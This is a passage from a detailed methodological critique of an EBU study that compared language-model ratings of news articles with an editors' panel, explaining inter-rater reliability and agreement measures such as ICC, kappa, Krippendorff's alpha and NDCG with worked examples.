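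The description of the rating scale matters more. Mel and Noir say that editors scored from 1 to 5, but more than half of the diversity scores are zeros. The editor whose diversity scores averaged 0.18 cannot have used a scale that starts at 1. YEP News describes the system's own scale as running from 0, "not at all", to 5, "very strong", so the mistake is probably in the description and not in the data. If the editors' instructions contained the same mistake, some editors might have given 1 to an article with none of the features, while others gave 0. The panel means would then be too high, and the models would look stricter than they were. This would most affect the finding that models underrate diversity. It would affect the top-five lists less, because an editor who adds a point to every low score changes the order of the articles only slightly.

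The study also refers to "over 4000" ratings. Thirty editors scoring 30 articles on four values could give at most 3,600 ratings, and the 27 who took part could give at most 3,240. At the reported completion rate, they probably gave between about 2,230 and 2,480. Adding the 960 scores needed for one complete run of all eight models would bring the total to at most about 3,440. The larger number makes the panel's verdicts look better supported than they were, but it does not affect which articles ranked highest.

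The averages reported for Command R+, 0.14 and 0.54, can't come from 30 whole-number scores. The nearest possible averages are 0.13 and 0.17 for the first, and 0.53 and 0.57 for the second. Both reported figures would fit 28 articles, so the model may have returned no usable score for two of the 30. Other explanations are possible, such as fractional scores or repeated runs. If the model did fail on two articles, the same failure rate would leave about 130 stories without a score on a day when 2,000 arrived.

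### No rerun with newer models

All eight models are now well behind the best available. Mel and Noir have not published a rerun with newer models, and as of December 2026 nobody else appears to have done so. The results show what 2024 models could do with these prompts, and current models may do better.

The trade-press trial by Hagar and colleagues used somewhat newer models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but the models rated leads for newsworthiness, not articles for editorial values. Most of their ratings fell within one point of a person's. The reporter who used the system found it less helpful for finer judgements, such as whether a lead was new or worth the time to report.

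Agreement within one point would be a generous standard for the EBU's scores. A program could look accurate on diversity by giving every article a 1, whatever its content, because 1 is within one point of 0, 1 and 2, and editors gave 0 more than half the time.

Newer models probably follow long instructions more exactly, but their scores might not agree more with the editors'. If a model started giving a diversity point for every quoted opinion, following the guide's literal wording, it would agree with the editors less even though it applied the rubric better. A rerun would show whether this happens, and it would take little work because the EBU already has the articles, the editors' scores and the prompts.

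### The authors' conclusion and their stated limitations

Mel and Noir conclude that language models can help select content according to editorial values and can partly automate work that only editors used to do. They call the overlap in the top five a "significant finding" because they think it shows that a model could identify the best content with an accuracy that reflects "the collective judgment of a team of editors".

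The researchers' own list of limitations supports a more modest conclusion. They say that 30 articles are too few to represent the full range of news, and that missing ratings left some articles with fewer judgements than others. They had to leave out some articles or editors when calculating how consistently the panel scored. The 27 editors also understood "forward-looking" and "diversity" in different ways, which limits how closely any model could match them all.

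They also mention translation as a limitation, because an English version may lose linguistic, cultural or political detail. Suppose a Swiss broadcaster publishes a report in Italian about farmers in the canton of Ticino. Under the models' guide, Italian speakers in Switzerland are a linguistic minority, but the English version no longer shows what language the farmers speak, so a model would have to infer it from the place names. The exchange also uses automatic translation in its daily work. YEP News translates stories into five languages with a tool called EuroVox, warns readers that minor errors may occur, and replaces the automatic version whenever a journalist has checked a translation.

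Mel and Noir also note that they did not examine biases the models may have acquired from their training data. They write elsewhere that human oversight "remains essential for nuanced judgment", which fits their results better than the claim about a team of editors. An overlap of three or four articles in five would be useful to an editor who still looks through the rest. Without an editor checking, even the best two models would have left out one of the panel's five favourites, and the other six would have left out two or three.

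The EBU was already preparing to use the system on YEP News when the study appeared in June 2025. The EBU's *AI-assisted news production and curation in the spotlight at editors’ workshop* (2025) describes a two-day meeting that spring in Aarhus, Denmark, where the project team consulted editors about developing the algorithm. The 20 journalists at the meeting also discussed the advantages and pitfalls of language models.

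Mel and Noir plan to collect more articles and ratings for their next study. Their dataset already includes traffic figures for rated articles that appeared on YEP News, which give them a starting point for the research on readers they have postponed.

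## How far do editors agree with one another?

If one editor gives a story 1 for diversity and another gives it 4, no model can match both, so researchers need to know how well editors agree with one another before judging a model against them. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), which compared people and programs labelling the mood of tweets, hypothesized that the level of agreement between people is roughly the upper limit on how well a program can do.

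That limit is higher when the model is compared with a panel's mean rating, because averaging partly cancels out individual editors' quirks. A model can then agree with the panel more closely than two editors agree with each other. But if the panel is small or its members differ widely, a second panel might have produced a noticeably different mean.

### The intraclass correlation

Mel and Noir measured the editors' agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between articles. Scores also vary for other reasons. Some editors are stricter than others with every article. An editor may also react unusually to one particular article, or simply be tired that afternoon. For the average of k editors, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*,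 write the ICC in a form equivalent to this:

ICC = article variance / (article variance + (strictness variance + remaining variance) / k)

Suppose the variance of the scores, a measure of their spread, has three parts: 1 from differences between articles, 1 from differences in editors' strictness and 2 from everything else. One editor's scores then have an ICC of 1/4, or 0.25. Averaging ten editors' scores raises the ICC to 0.77, and averaging twenty raises it to 0.87, although no individual editor has become more reliable.

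Researchers have to estimate these variances from the ratings. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, give the standard formula for the version that the EBU study uses, known as ICC(2,k):

ICC(2,k) = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (MSR − MSE) / n)

Here n is the number of articles. MSB measures the spread between the articles' averages, MSR the spread between the raters' averages, and MSE the remaining variation. In Shrout and Fleiss's example, four judges rate six items, giving MSB = 11.24, MSR = 32.49 and MSE = 1.02. The result is 10.22 / 16.49, or 0.62.

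The formula printed in the EBU study has an extra term in the denominator, (k − 1)/n × MSE, which would lower the result in this example to 0.60. The mistake probably did not affect the reported values, because Mel and Noir say they calculated them with Pingouin, a Python statistics package whose code uses the standard formula.

### From a panel to one editor

The reported values describe the average of many editors. A rearranged version of the Spearman-Brown formula, which relates the reliability of an average to that of a single rating, converts them to the reliability of one editor:

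r₁ = rₖ / (k − (k − 1) × rₖ)

Here rₖ is the reliability of the average of k editors' ratings, and r₁ is the reliability of one editor's ratings. The calculation depends on k, which Mel and Noir do not state, so the table shows two cases. The last column gives the number of editors whose ratings a newsroom would have to average to reach a reliability of 0.75, calculated from the same relationship.

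| Value | Panel average (reported) | One editor, if k = 10 | One editor, if k = 20 | Editors needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | 0.942 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 2 to 4 |
| Cross-border relevance | 0.891 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 4 to 8 |
| Diversity | 0.791 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 8 to 16 |
| Forward-looking | 0.747 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 11 to 21 |

The true k probably lies between the two cases. The editors gave 293 zeros for diversity, 55.1% of their scores for that value, so they gave about 532 diversity scores in total. At most 17 editors can therefore have scored all 30 articles for diversity. If fewer than ten editors remained in the calculation, the single-editor values would be higher than those in the table.

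The panel column is the right one for deciding whether the panel mean is steady enough to judge models against. Its values suggest that the mean is steady enough for in-depth analysis, but they give less support for forward-looking stories.

The single-editor columns are the relevant ones for a newsroom where one person decides. On the forward-looking value, only 13% to 23% of the variation in individual scores reflects differences between articles. The rest depends on who is rating and how that person happened to see the story. An article about a town's new heating scheme might get a 4 from the morning editor and a 1 from the afternoon editor.

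*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) recommends the single-rater version of the coefficient when one person's rating will be used in practice. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study of interpersonal warmth that shows why. The average of 30 observers' ratings had a reliability of 0.90, but the researcher drew conclusions about single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30. Shrout and Fleiss recommend reporting both figures in such cases. Pingouin calculates both by default, so the EBU could publish the single-editor values without new work.

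Because single-editor reliability is low, a model whose rating differs from an editor's is not necessarily wrong. If the PSA rates a story 3 for its forward-looking approach and an editor rates it 1, another editor might have disagreed with the first just as much. Tests that compare a model with one editor left out of the panel account for this disagreement among editors.

### How certain the four values are

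Mel and Noir use Koo and Li's labels, in which reliability below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. The panel's reliability is excellent for in-depth analysis, good for cross-border relevance and diversity, and moderate, just short of good, for forward-looking. With k = 20, a single editor's reliability would be poor on all four.

Koo and Li apply the labels to the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, not just to the estimate. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, also recommends reporting intervals. The EBU study gives none. A rough calculation for 30 articles, using a simpler formula that ignores differences in editors' strictness, gives about 0.60 to 0.86 for forward-looking and 0.67 to 0.89 for diversity. These ranges overlap too much to show which value editors agree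 on less. Agreement on in-depth analysis is clearly higher, at about 0.91 to 0.97.

The choice of articles also affects the ICC. If nearly all the articles in a sample score 0 for diversity, the scores vary so little between articles that even small disagreements between editors can make the ICC low. For example, if the editors' disagreements have a variance of 1, increasing the variance between articles from 0.3 to 1.2 raises the ICC for a single editor's ratings from 0.23 to 0.55, even though the editors are no more consistent.

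This may partly explain the low ICC values for diversity and forward-looking, where about half the scores were zeros. Mel and Noir's charts show fairly good consensus on articles with low scores. A sample with more stories about minorities might therefore give a higher ICC for diversity. It might also reveal disagreements that are hard to see when so many scores are zero.

### Strict and lenient editors

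The editor who averaged 0.18 for diversity, User 02 in the anonymised data, was strict on other values too, with a highest average of 1.89, for in-depth analysis. User 19, who averaged 3.2 for diversity, was also generous on other values, averaging 3.7 for cross-border relevance. Mel and Noir also count Users 03 and 08 among the strict editors, and Users 04 and 16 among the more generous.

These differences matter if a newsroom selects only stories that reach a fixed score, such as 3. User 02's diversity scores add up to about five points at most, so no more than one article can have reached that cutoff. User 19's average score would have passed it. Some of the gap may come from the articles themselves, because participation was uneven and editors did not all rate the same ones.

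Differences in editors' strictness matter less when the ratings are used to rank articles. If one editor gives four articles 0, 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, they put the articles in the same order. But the version of the ICC in the EBU study measures absolute agreement, so it counts differences in strictness as error. In this example, the ICC for a single editor's ratings would be only 0.45. A version that measures consistency excludes constant differences between editors and would be 1.

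The gap between absolute agreement and consistency can be large in real use too. In Shrout and Fleiss's example, a single judge's reliability is 0.29 for absolute agreement and 0.71 for consistency. The single-editor values for the EBU panel may therefore understate how similarly editors would rank stories. Pingouin also reports the consistency version, and publishing it would show how much of the disagreement comes from some editors scoring more strictly than others.

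If the editors disagree mainly because some are stricter than others, the EBU could correct for this by subtracting each editor's average from their scores before combining them, provided the editors had rated similar articles. It could also have editors score a few practice articles and discuss them before the real test. Mel and Noir suggest that their findings could help develop such calibration.

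### What happened to incomplete ratings

The usual calculation of ICC(2,k) requires every editor to rate every article. Many editors did not, so Mel and Noir left out those who had not rated a minimum set of articles on the value in question. They also mention omitting some articles. Because they made these exclusions separately for each value, k, the number of editors, may differ between values.

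The reported reliability therefore describes the more diligent editors on the panel. They may have read the guidance more carefully and so agreed more than the full panel would. They may equally have been unusual in other ways, so the direction of any bias is uncertain. The panel means used to judge the models seem to include every editor's scores. If so, the ICC and the means describe somewhat different groups of editors.

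When ratings are missing, differences in strictness can also distort rankings, because some articles happen to get stricter editors than others. To account for this, ten Hove and colleagues count part of the strictness variance as error even when only the ranking matters. That part is larger when the groups of editors rating different articles overlap less.

They also replace k with the harmonic mean of the number of raters per article, which gives more weight to articles with few raters. For two articles with 10 and 30 raters, the harmonic mean is 15, while the arithmetic mean is 20.

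The ICC can also be calculated without dropping editors. According to R Documentation's *ICC {psych}*, a function for the programming language R can calculate it with missing ratings. The EBU could run this function on the existing data to check whether the four values change.

### Disagreement as error

Researchers can interpret the editors' disagreement as error that they should reduce or average away. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat disagreement in professional judgement this way in their book *Noise*. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, summarises the three kinds of unwanted variation they describe. Level noise is a difference in general severity, like that between User 02 and User 19. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is one person judging the same case differently on different days, as when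 a radiologist reads the same mammogram in two ways.

Correcting for editors' strictness would remove only level noise. Econlib quotes the book's claim that noise is "mostly a product not of level differences but of interactions", meaning how particular judges treat particular cases. The EBU study cannot separate pattern noise from occasion noise because each editor scored each article only once. Asking the editors to rescore ten of the articles a month later would help estimate how often they disagree with themselves.

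Some disagreement about news is clearly error. For example, if an article names two sources and an editor notices only one, the editor has made a mistake. Averaging ratings reduces the effect of such mistakes, and better instructions may prevent them.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) show that detailed guidelines can greatly increase agreement. They divided 60 people into three groups and had them label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group gave its personal opinion, another applied detailed guidelines, and the third had only a short definition. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the personal opinion group scored 0.20 and the detailed guidelines group 0.78. The short definition did not improve agreement over personal opinion, with a score of 0.15.

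The EBU's guide gives editors more than a short definition but still leaves room for their own judgement. Their disagreement is harder to interpret because they were applying a mix of the EBU's rules and their own. Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to decide, and state, whether people should give their own views or apply one agreed view. Having editors use the models' longer guide would show how much of their disagreement better instructions could remove.

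However, higher agreement would not prove that the guide was right. Editors who all followed a rule that poverty does not count as a disadvantage would agree about a report on homeless people, even if some of them thought the rule was wrong.

### Disagreement as legitimate difference

Editors may also disagree because more than one answer is reasonable. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between people's labels. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold. Plank also accepts that people make mistakes, and calls separating these from real differences an important unsolved problem.

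Editors on a European panel have obvious reasons to differ in this way. Consider a report on a Russian-language school in Latvia. An editor in Riga who has run a dozen stories on the subject this year may not consider it under-reported, while an editor in Lisbon may never have seen one. Both can apply the definition of diversity correctly and give very different scores, because whether a subject is under-reported depends on where the audience lives. This example is hypothetical, since Mel and Noir do not compare editors by country.

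A panel mean hides such differences. If five editors give the school story 0 and five give it 5, the mean is 2.5, the same as if five give it 2 and five give it 3. A model that scores the story 2 or 3 looks accurate in both cases, but in the first it matches none of the editors. Mel and Noir report that an article's highest and lowest scores differed by about two points on average, so splits as wide as the first were probably uncommon.

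Mel and Noir's method for spotting unusual scores can flag a minority view as an anomaly. It finds the range covering the middle half of an article's scores, and flags any score that lies more than one and a half times the width of that range beyond either end. If at least three quarters of the editors give an article 0, the range has no width, and the method flags every other score, even a 1. An editor whose score is flagged may have misread the article, or may be the only person on the panel who knows the community it describes. Mel and Noir do not report removing flagged scores.

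Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue that variation is worth preserving for its own sake because it reflects the range of people's values. They cite research on datasets of people's preferences between AI-written answers, in which people disagreed on over 30% of the examples and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. News ratings may be different, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that a dissenting editor is mistaken.

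### Telling error from difference

Editors' agreement probably varies between the EBU's four values. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places rating tasks on a spectrum of subjectivity, from those where disagreement mostly reflects mistakes to those where raters must draw on their own beliefs. In-depth analysis seems closer to the first end because it involves countable sources and named experts. A forward-looking story should be "inspiring" according to the editors' guide, and people can reasonably differ about what inspires them.

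*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test whether raters who disagree are applying the same standard. Raters explain their scores, then judge whether one another's scores and explanations are valid. If most of the variation in these judgements comes from the articles, some articles are hard to rate, and the raters are probably applying the same standard. If it comes mainly from individual raters, or from pairs who regularly accept each other's reasoning, the raters probably hold different standards.

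Chew and colleagues tried their approach on a dataset in which four people had judged 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other. The same people reviewed the pooled answers and explanations two months later. When Chew and colleagues treated the consensus answer as correct, differences between the texts accounted for more of the errors than differences between people or between sessions, though all three contributed. Editorial values leave more room for personal standards than sentence logic does, so differences between people could matter more for news.

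As a simpler first check, the EBU could test whether editors from the same country agree more with one another than with the rest of the panel. With only 27 editors, many countries would have just one or two, so the EBU might have to group countries by region or recruit more editors.

The exchange may still need one score for each story. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue a binding ruling by majority but publish the dissenting opinions. The EBU could likewise keep each editor's score alongside the panel mean, and test a model separately on the articles where the editors disagreed.

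## How is a model's agreement with a panel of editors measured?

Mel and Noir compared the models' rankings with the panel's using two measures, both based only on the top five articles. Many other measures exist, and a model can score very well on one and very poorly on another.

Here are invented diversity scores for ten articles. Half of the editors' scores are 0, roughly as in the EBU study, and all are whole numbers for simplicity. Plus One scores every article one point higher than the editors do. All Zero gives every article 0. Upside Down gives 0 to the same articles as the editors but puts the others in nearly the reverse order.

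| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Plus One | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| All Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upside Down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The next table shows how the three models do on the most common measures of scoring agreement.

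| Measure | What it captures | Plus One | All Zero | Upside Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Share of identical scores | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Within-one-point agreement | Share of scores at most one point apart | 100% | 70% | 60% |
| Spearman's rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders | 1.00 | Undefined | 0.74 |
| Cohen's kappa | Exact agreement beyond chance | −0.16 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
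| Weighted kappa | The same, with credit for near misses | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Agreement beyond chance for any number of raters | 0.78 | −0.18 | 0.35 |

Upside Down would be the worst of the three for finding diverse stories, yet it comes first on exact agreement and on Cohen's kappa.

### Exact and within-one-point agreement

Exact agreement is the number of identical scores divided by the number of scores compared. Within-one-point agreement also counts scores that differ by one. Neither works well with a panel mean, because a model that gives whole numbers can never match a mean of 2.15. Researchers can compare the model with each editor separately instead. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models' language skills, uses exact and within-one-point agreement for pairs of raters, and correlation and average differences for panel means.

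Exact agreement understates how useful Plus One is, because an editor could correct its scores by subtracting a point. Within-one-point agreement is lenient, especially on a short scale. Two raters who picked scores at random from 0 to 5 would land within one point of each other 44% of the time, compared with 28% on a ten-point scale. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) used a ten-point scale to compare three models with experts who had marked graduate students' literature reviews. Each model's best within-one-point agreement with any expert was between 59% and 88%. Those percentages would be less impressive on the PSA's scale.

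Exact agreement is misleading when many scores are 0. A model that always answered 0 on diversity would match 55.1% of the editors' scores. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) describes the same problem in essay marking, where giving every essay the most common mark can be right 60% of the time.

The problem is worse for rarer features. Artstein discusses a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, of which only about 200 were part of a passage renaming a gene. If two people each marked 200 entirely different ones, they would still agree on 98% of the text.

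### Rank correlation

A newsroom that only wants to know which articles to read first can ignore the scores themselves and compare the order. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank, gives tied articles their average rank, and correlates the two sets of ranks:

ρ = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

Here rᵢ is article i's rank according to the editors, sᵢ is its rank according to the model, and r̄ and s̄ are the average ranks. All Zero has no result because all its ranks are equal, which makes the denominator 0.

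Plus One has a perfect correlation of 1, although none of its scores is right. James therefore treats correlation as a measure of association, not of reliability in the strict sense. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation only as a first check on models that rate text and then applies Cohen's kappa, because a model can correlate perfectly with people while consistently scoring lower or higher than they do.

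Zeros cause trouble here too. Upside Down has a correlation of 0.74, even though it ranks the most diverse article, J, level with the second most diverse and below three others. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, shows why, because it compares articles two at a time:

τ = (C − D) / √((P − T₁)(P − T₂))

C is the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. P is the total number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs that the editors and the model tied, respectively. Ten articles make 45 pairs. In 25 of them, one article has a 0 and the other doesn't. Upside Down puts all 25 of these easy pairs in the same order as the editors, but it reverses eight of the ten pairs an editor cares about, which are those among the five articles with nonzero scores. With 11 ties for each rater, τ is (25 − 8)/(45 − 11), or 0.5.

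For the five articles with scores above 0, Upside Down's Spearman correlation is −0.95. The EBU could report a separate correlation like this for articles whose panel mean is clearly above 0. Using panel means for all 30 articles would break most of the ties but not solve the problem. A difference between means of 0.1 and 0.2 is mostly noise, but if the two articles are neighbours in the ranking, it counts as much as a difference between neighbours with means of 1 and 4.

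### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters' agreement exceeds what they would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed exact agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater gave the same number of 0s, 1s and so on but assigned them to articles at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

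For a model that always answers 0 on diversity, pₒ and the expected agreement, pₑ, are both 0.551, because the editors give 0 55.1% of the time. Kappa is therefore 0, as it should be for a model that provides no information. For Upside Down, pₒ is 0.60. Both it and the editors give 0 to half the articles, which contributes 0.25 to pₑ, and the other scores contribute 0.07, for a total of 0.32. Kappa is then 0.28/0.68, or 0.41, because Upside Down perfectly separates the zeros from the other scores.

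Correcting for chance can greatly change how good a model looks. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared the verdicts of 21 models with those of people who had chosen the better of two AI-written answers. On one widely used test, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of any model, but it was only 0.511, while its exact agreement was 0.849. Chance cannot explain the whole gap, because with two equally common verdicts pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which the researchers left out of exact agreement but apparently kept when calculating kappa.

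Kappa also depends on how common each score is, so researchers cannot safely compare kappas across the four editorial values. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe two examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether the dogs were fit to breed. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because almost all the dogs passed. When the team rearranged the data so that about half the dogs passed but the examiners still agreed on 53, kappa rose to 0.77.

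The low value was still a useful warning, because the examiners agreed on only one of the eight dogs that at least one of them failed. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement separately for each category, using 2a / (2a + d), where a is the number of cases that both raters put in the category and d is the number on which they disagreed. For the dogs, this gives 94% for passes and 22% for failures. The same calculation makes the weakness of All Zero obvious, with 67% agreement on zeros and 0% on everything else.

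### Weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as wrong as a 0 against a 5, which is why Plus One scores below zero. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) uses the version most common in essay marking, in which the penalty grows with the square of the difference:

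κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the number of articles that the editors scored i and the model scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty, here (i − j)². Plus One's average squared difference from the editors is 1. Shuffling its scores among the ten articles would raise the average to 4.78. Its weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/4.78, or 0.79.

Like the ICC, weighted kappa depends on how varied the articles are. The editors' scores in the example have a variance of 1.89. If the variance were only 0.5, Plus One's weighted kappa would fall to 0.50, even though Plus One would still score every article exactly one point too high.

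Kappa requires both raters to use the same fixed set of scores, so it can't be used with a panel mean of 2.15. The concordance correlation coefficient, which James also describes, works with such means. It lowers the ordinary correlation when one rater's scores are higher or more spread out than the other's. Plus One scores 0.79 on this measure too.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have scored the same articles. The EBU had 27 editors and many missing scores, a situation that Krippendorff's alpha can handle. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

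α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores given to the same article, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole collection. The calculation leaves out articles with only one score, since there is no other score to compare it with, but it can include editors who skipped some articles.

Alpha depends on how the researcher chooses to measure disagreement. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four people rate up to 12 items each. Alpha is 0.743 if their scores are treated as unordered labels, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers with equal steps between them. A published alpha is hard to interpret without knowing which version it is. The alphas for the three invented models treat scores as numbers with equal steps, so a difference of 2 counts four times as much as a difference of 1.

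Alpha estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled scores, while kappa uses each rater's own scores. Alpha therefore penalizes a rater more for being consistently stricter or more lenient than the others. All Zero has an alpha of −0.18, below its kappa of 0, because its scores average 1.1 points lower than the editors'.

Adding one model to a panel of 27 editors would hardly change the panel's alpha, however bad the model was. The EBU could instead calculate alpha between the model and each editor, then average the results. It would still need to compare that average with what a good editor would get, because chance correction only shows what a useless model would get. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALTRA-TEST* that individual raters also disagree with the majority, so even a good human rater would not get a perfect score.

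### Top-5 overlap

Mel and Noir report the top-5 overlap as a fraction of five, which they call Precision@5. Its chance baseline is easy to calculate. There are 142,506 ways to choose five articles from 30. The probability that a random list shares exactly k articles with the editors' list is

P(k) = C(5, k) × C(25, 5 − k) / C(30, 5)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k = 4, there are five ways to choose four of the editors' favourites and 25 ways to choose the remaining article, which makes 125 lists.

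| Articles shared | Exactly this many, by chance | At least this many, by chance | Models in the EBU study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.3% | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 44.4% | 62.7% | 0 |
| 2 | 16.1% | 18.3% | 3 |
| 3 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 3 |
| 4 | 0.09% | 0.09% | 2 |
| 5 | 0.0007% | 0.0007% | 0 |

Command R+, Mistral Large and WizardLM 2 each shared two articles with the editors, which is weak evidence on its own because almost one random list in five would do as well. A single model chosen in advance would be unlikely to share three articles with the editors by chance, and even less likely to share four.

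But Mel and Noir tested eight models and then highlighted the best. Among eight random lists, the chance that at least one shares three or more articles with the editors is 16%, so luck could reasonably explain a best result of three. The chance that at least one shares four or more is 0.7%, about eight times the chance for a single list, so Qwen 72B and Mistral NeMo almost certainly did better than random selection.

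It is much less certain that the two did better than the other six models. On average, the eight models found about 58% of the editors' favourites. If every model had a 58% chance of finding each favourite, two or three of the eight would be expected to share at least four articles with the editors, and there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. The EBU's results are similar, so they are compatible with all eight models being equally good. The calculation is rough because it treats the models' choices as independent, although six of them chose article 28.

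Top-5 overlap also gives no credit for near misses. A model loses the same amount for choosing the editors' sixth favourite as for choosing the article they liked least. It gets a perfect score for choosing the right five articles in any order.

### NDCG

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) takes account of both position and how highly the editors rated each article. Mel and Noir calculate it for the top five:

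DCG = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to 5

NDCG = DCG / (DCG of the editors' own top five)

Here relᵢ is the editors' mean score for the article that the model put in position i. The logarithm gives lower positions less weight, with the first five weighted 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. The model's own scores affect only the order, so Plus One would get a perfect 1.

| Model | Articles shared | NDCG |
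|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 4 | 0.95 |
| Mistral NeMo | 4 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 0.91 |
| Command R+ | 2 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 0.81 |
| WizardLM 2 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Mistral Large | 2 | 0.51 |

Command R+ and Mistral Large each included two of the editors' top five articles in their own top five, but their NDCG scores are very different. Command R+ ranked the editors' top two articles first and second. Mistral Large ranked its two matches fourth and fifth, below three articles outside the editors' top five. If the editors rated their top five about equally, Mistral Large's NDCG of 0.51 means that they rated those three articles only about a third as high.

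Although NDCG runs from 0 to 1, a random order scores well above 0. For example, if the editors' mean ratings were 3.0, 2.8, 2.6, 2.5 and 2.4 for their top five articles, and 1.2 for the average article, the editors' own list would have a DCG of 8.07. The five weights add up to 2.95, so a random list would have an expected DCG of 1.2 × 2.95, or 3.54, and an expected NDCG of 3.54/8.07, or about 0.44. All Zero would get the same score on average if a newsroom broke its ties at random. By this baseline, Mistral Large's NDCG of 0.51 is only slightly better than that of a random order.

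The baseline is often high in other fields too. Karmaker and Feng (2022), in *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation*, calculated it for 10,000 web search queries and found that a random order would score 0.5 to 0.6 on many of them. They propose rescaled versions, one of which, for a list at least as good as random, is

rescaled NDCG = (NDCG − random NDCG) / (1 − random NDCG)

Rescaling with a baseline of 0.44 changes Qwen's score from 0.95 to 0.91 and Mistral Large's from 0.51 to 0.13. On the 1,000 queries where ranking methods improved least on a random order, this rescaling changed whether two methods differed significantly in 46 of 140 comparisons. The EBU could calculate the real baseline for its study from the editors' scores.

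NDCG can also stay high when a model misorders or misses the top articles. With the same invented means, a model that picked the right five articles but put them in reverse order would get 0.95. A model that missed all five and chose the next five instead would get 0.80 if those had a mean of 2.2. This leniency is reasonable, since an editor would lose little by reading articles rated 2.2 instead of 2.4. But it also means the gaps between Qwen, Mistral NeMo, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B are too small to choose between them.

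Scoring the whole list instead of the top five would make the numbers even less informative. In *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013) prove that standard NDCG without a cutoff approaches 1 for every ranking method as the number of items grows. NDCG can still show which of two methods is better, but on a list of thousands of stories, even a poor model would seem close to perfect.

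### Choosing a measure for each use

If editors will see only stories rated above a threshold, the model and the panel need to agree on whether each story passes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls the share of matching decisions "decision consistency". In its experiment on toxic comments, the model that scored best on commonly used agreement measures performed 34% worse than the model that would have been chosen by allowing for comments with more than one reasonable rating.

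Decision consistency has its own problem with rare stories. With a threshold of 3, the editors in the invented example select two articles out of ten. All Zero selects none and still makes the right decision 80% of the time. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend a measure that gives equal weight to selected and rejected items:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

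Sensitivity is the share of the editors' selections that the model also selects, and specificity is the share of their rejections that it also rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. All Zero scores 0.50, the same as guessing. Plus One scores 0.94 because it selects one article that the editors rejected, and raising its threshold to 4 would correct this error. Upside Down scores 0.38.

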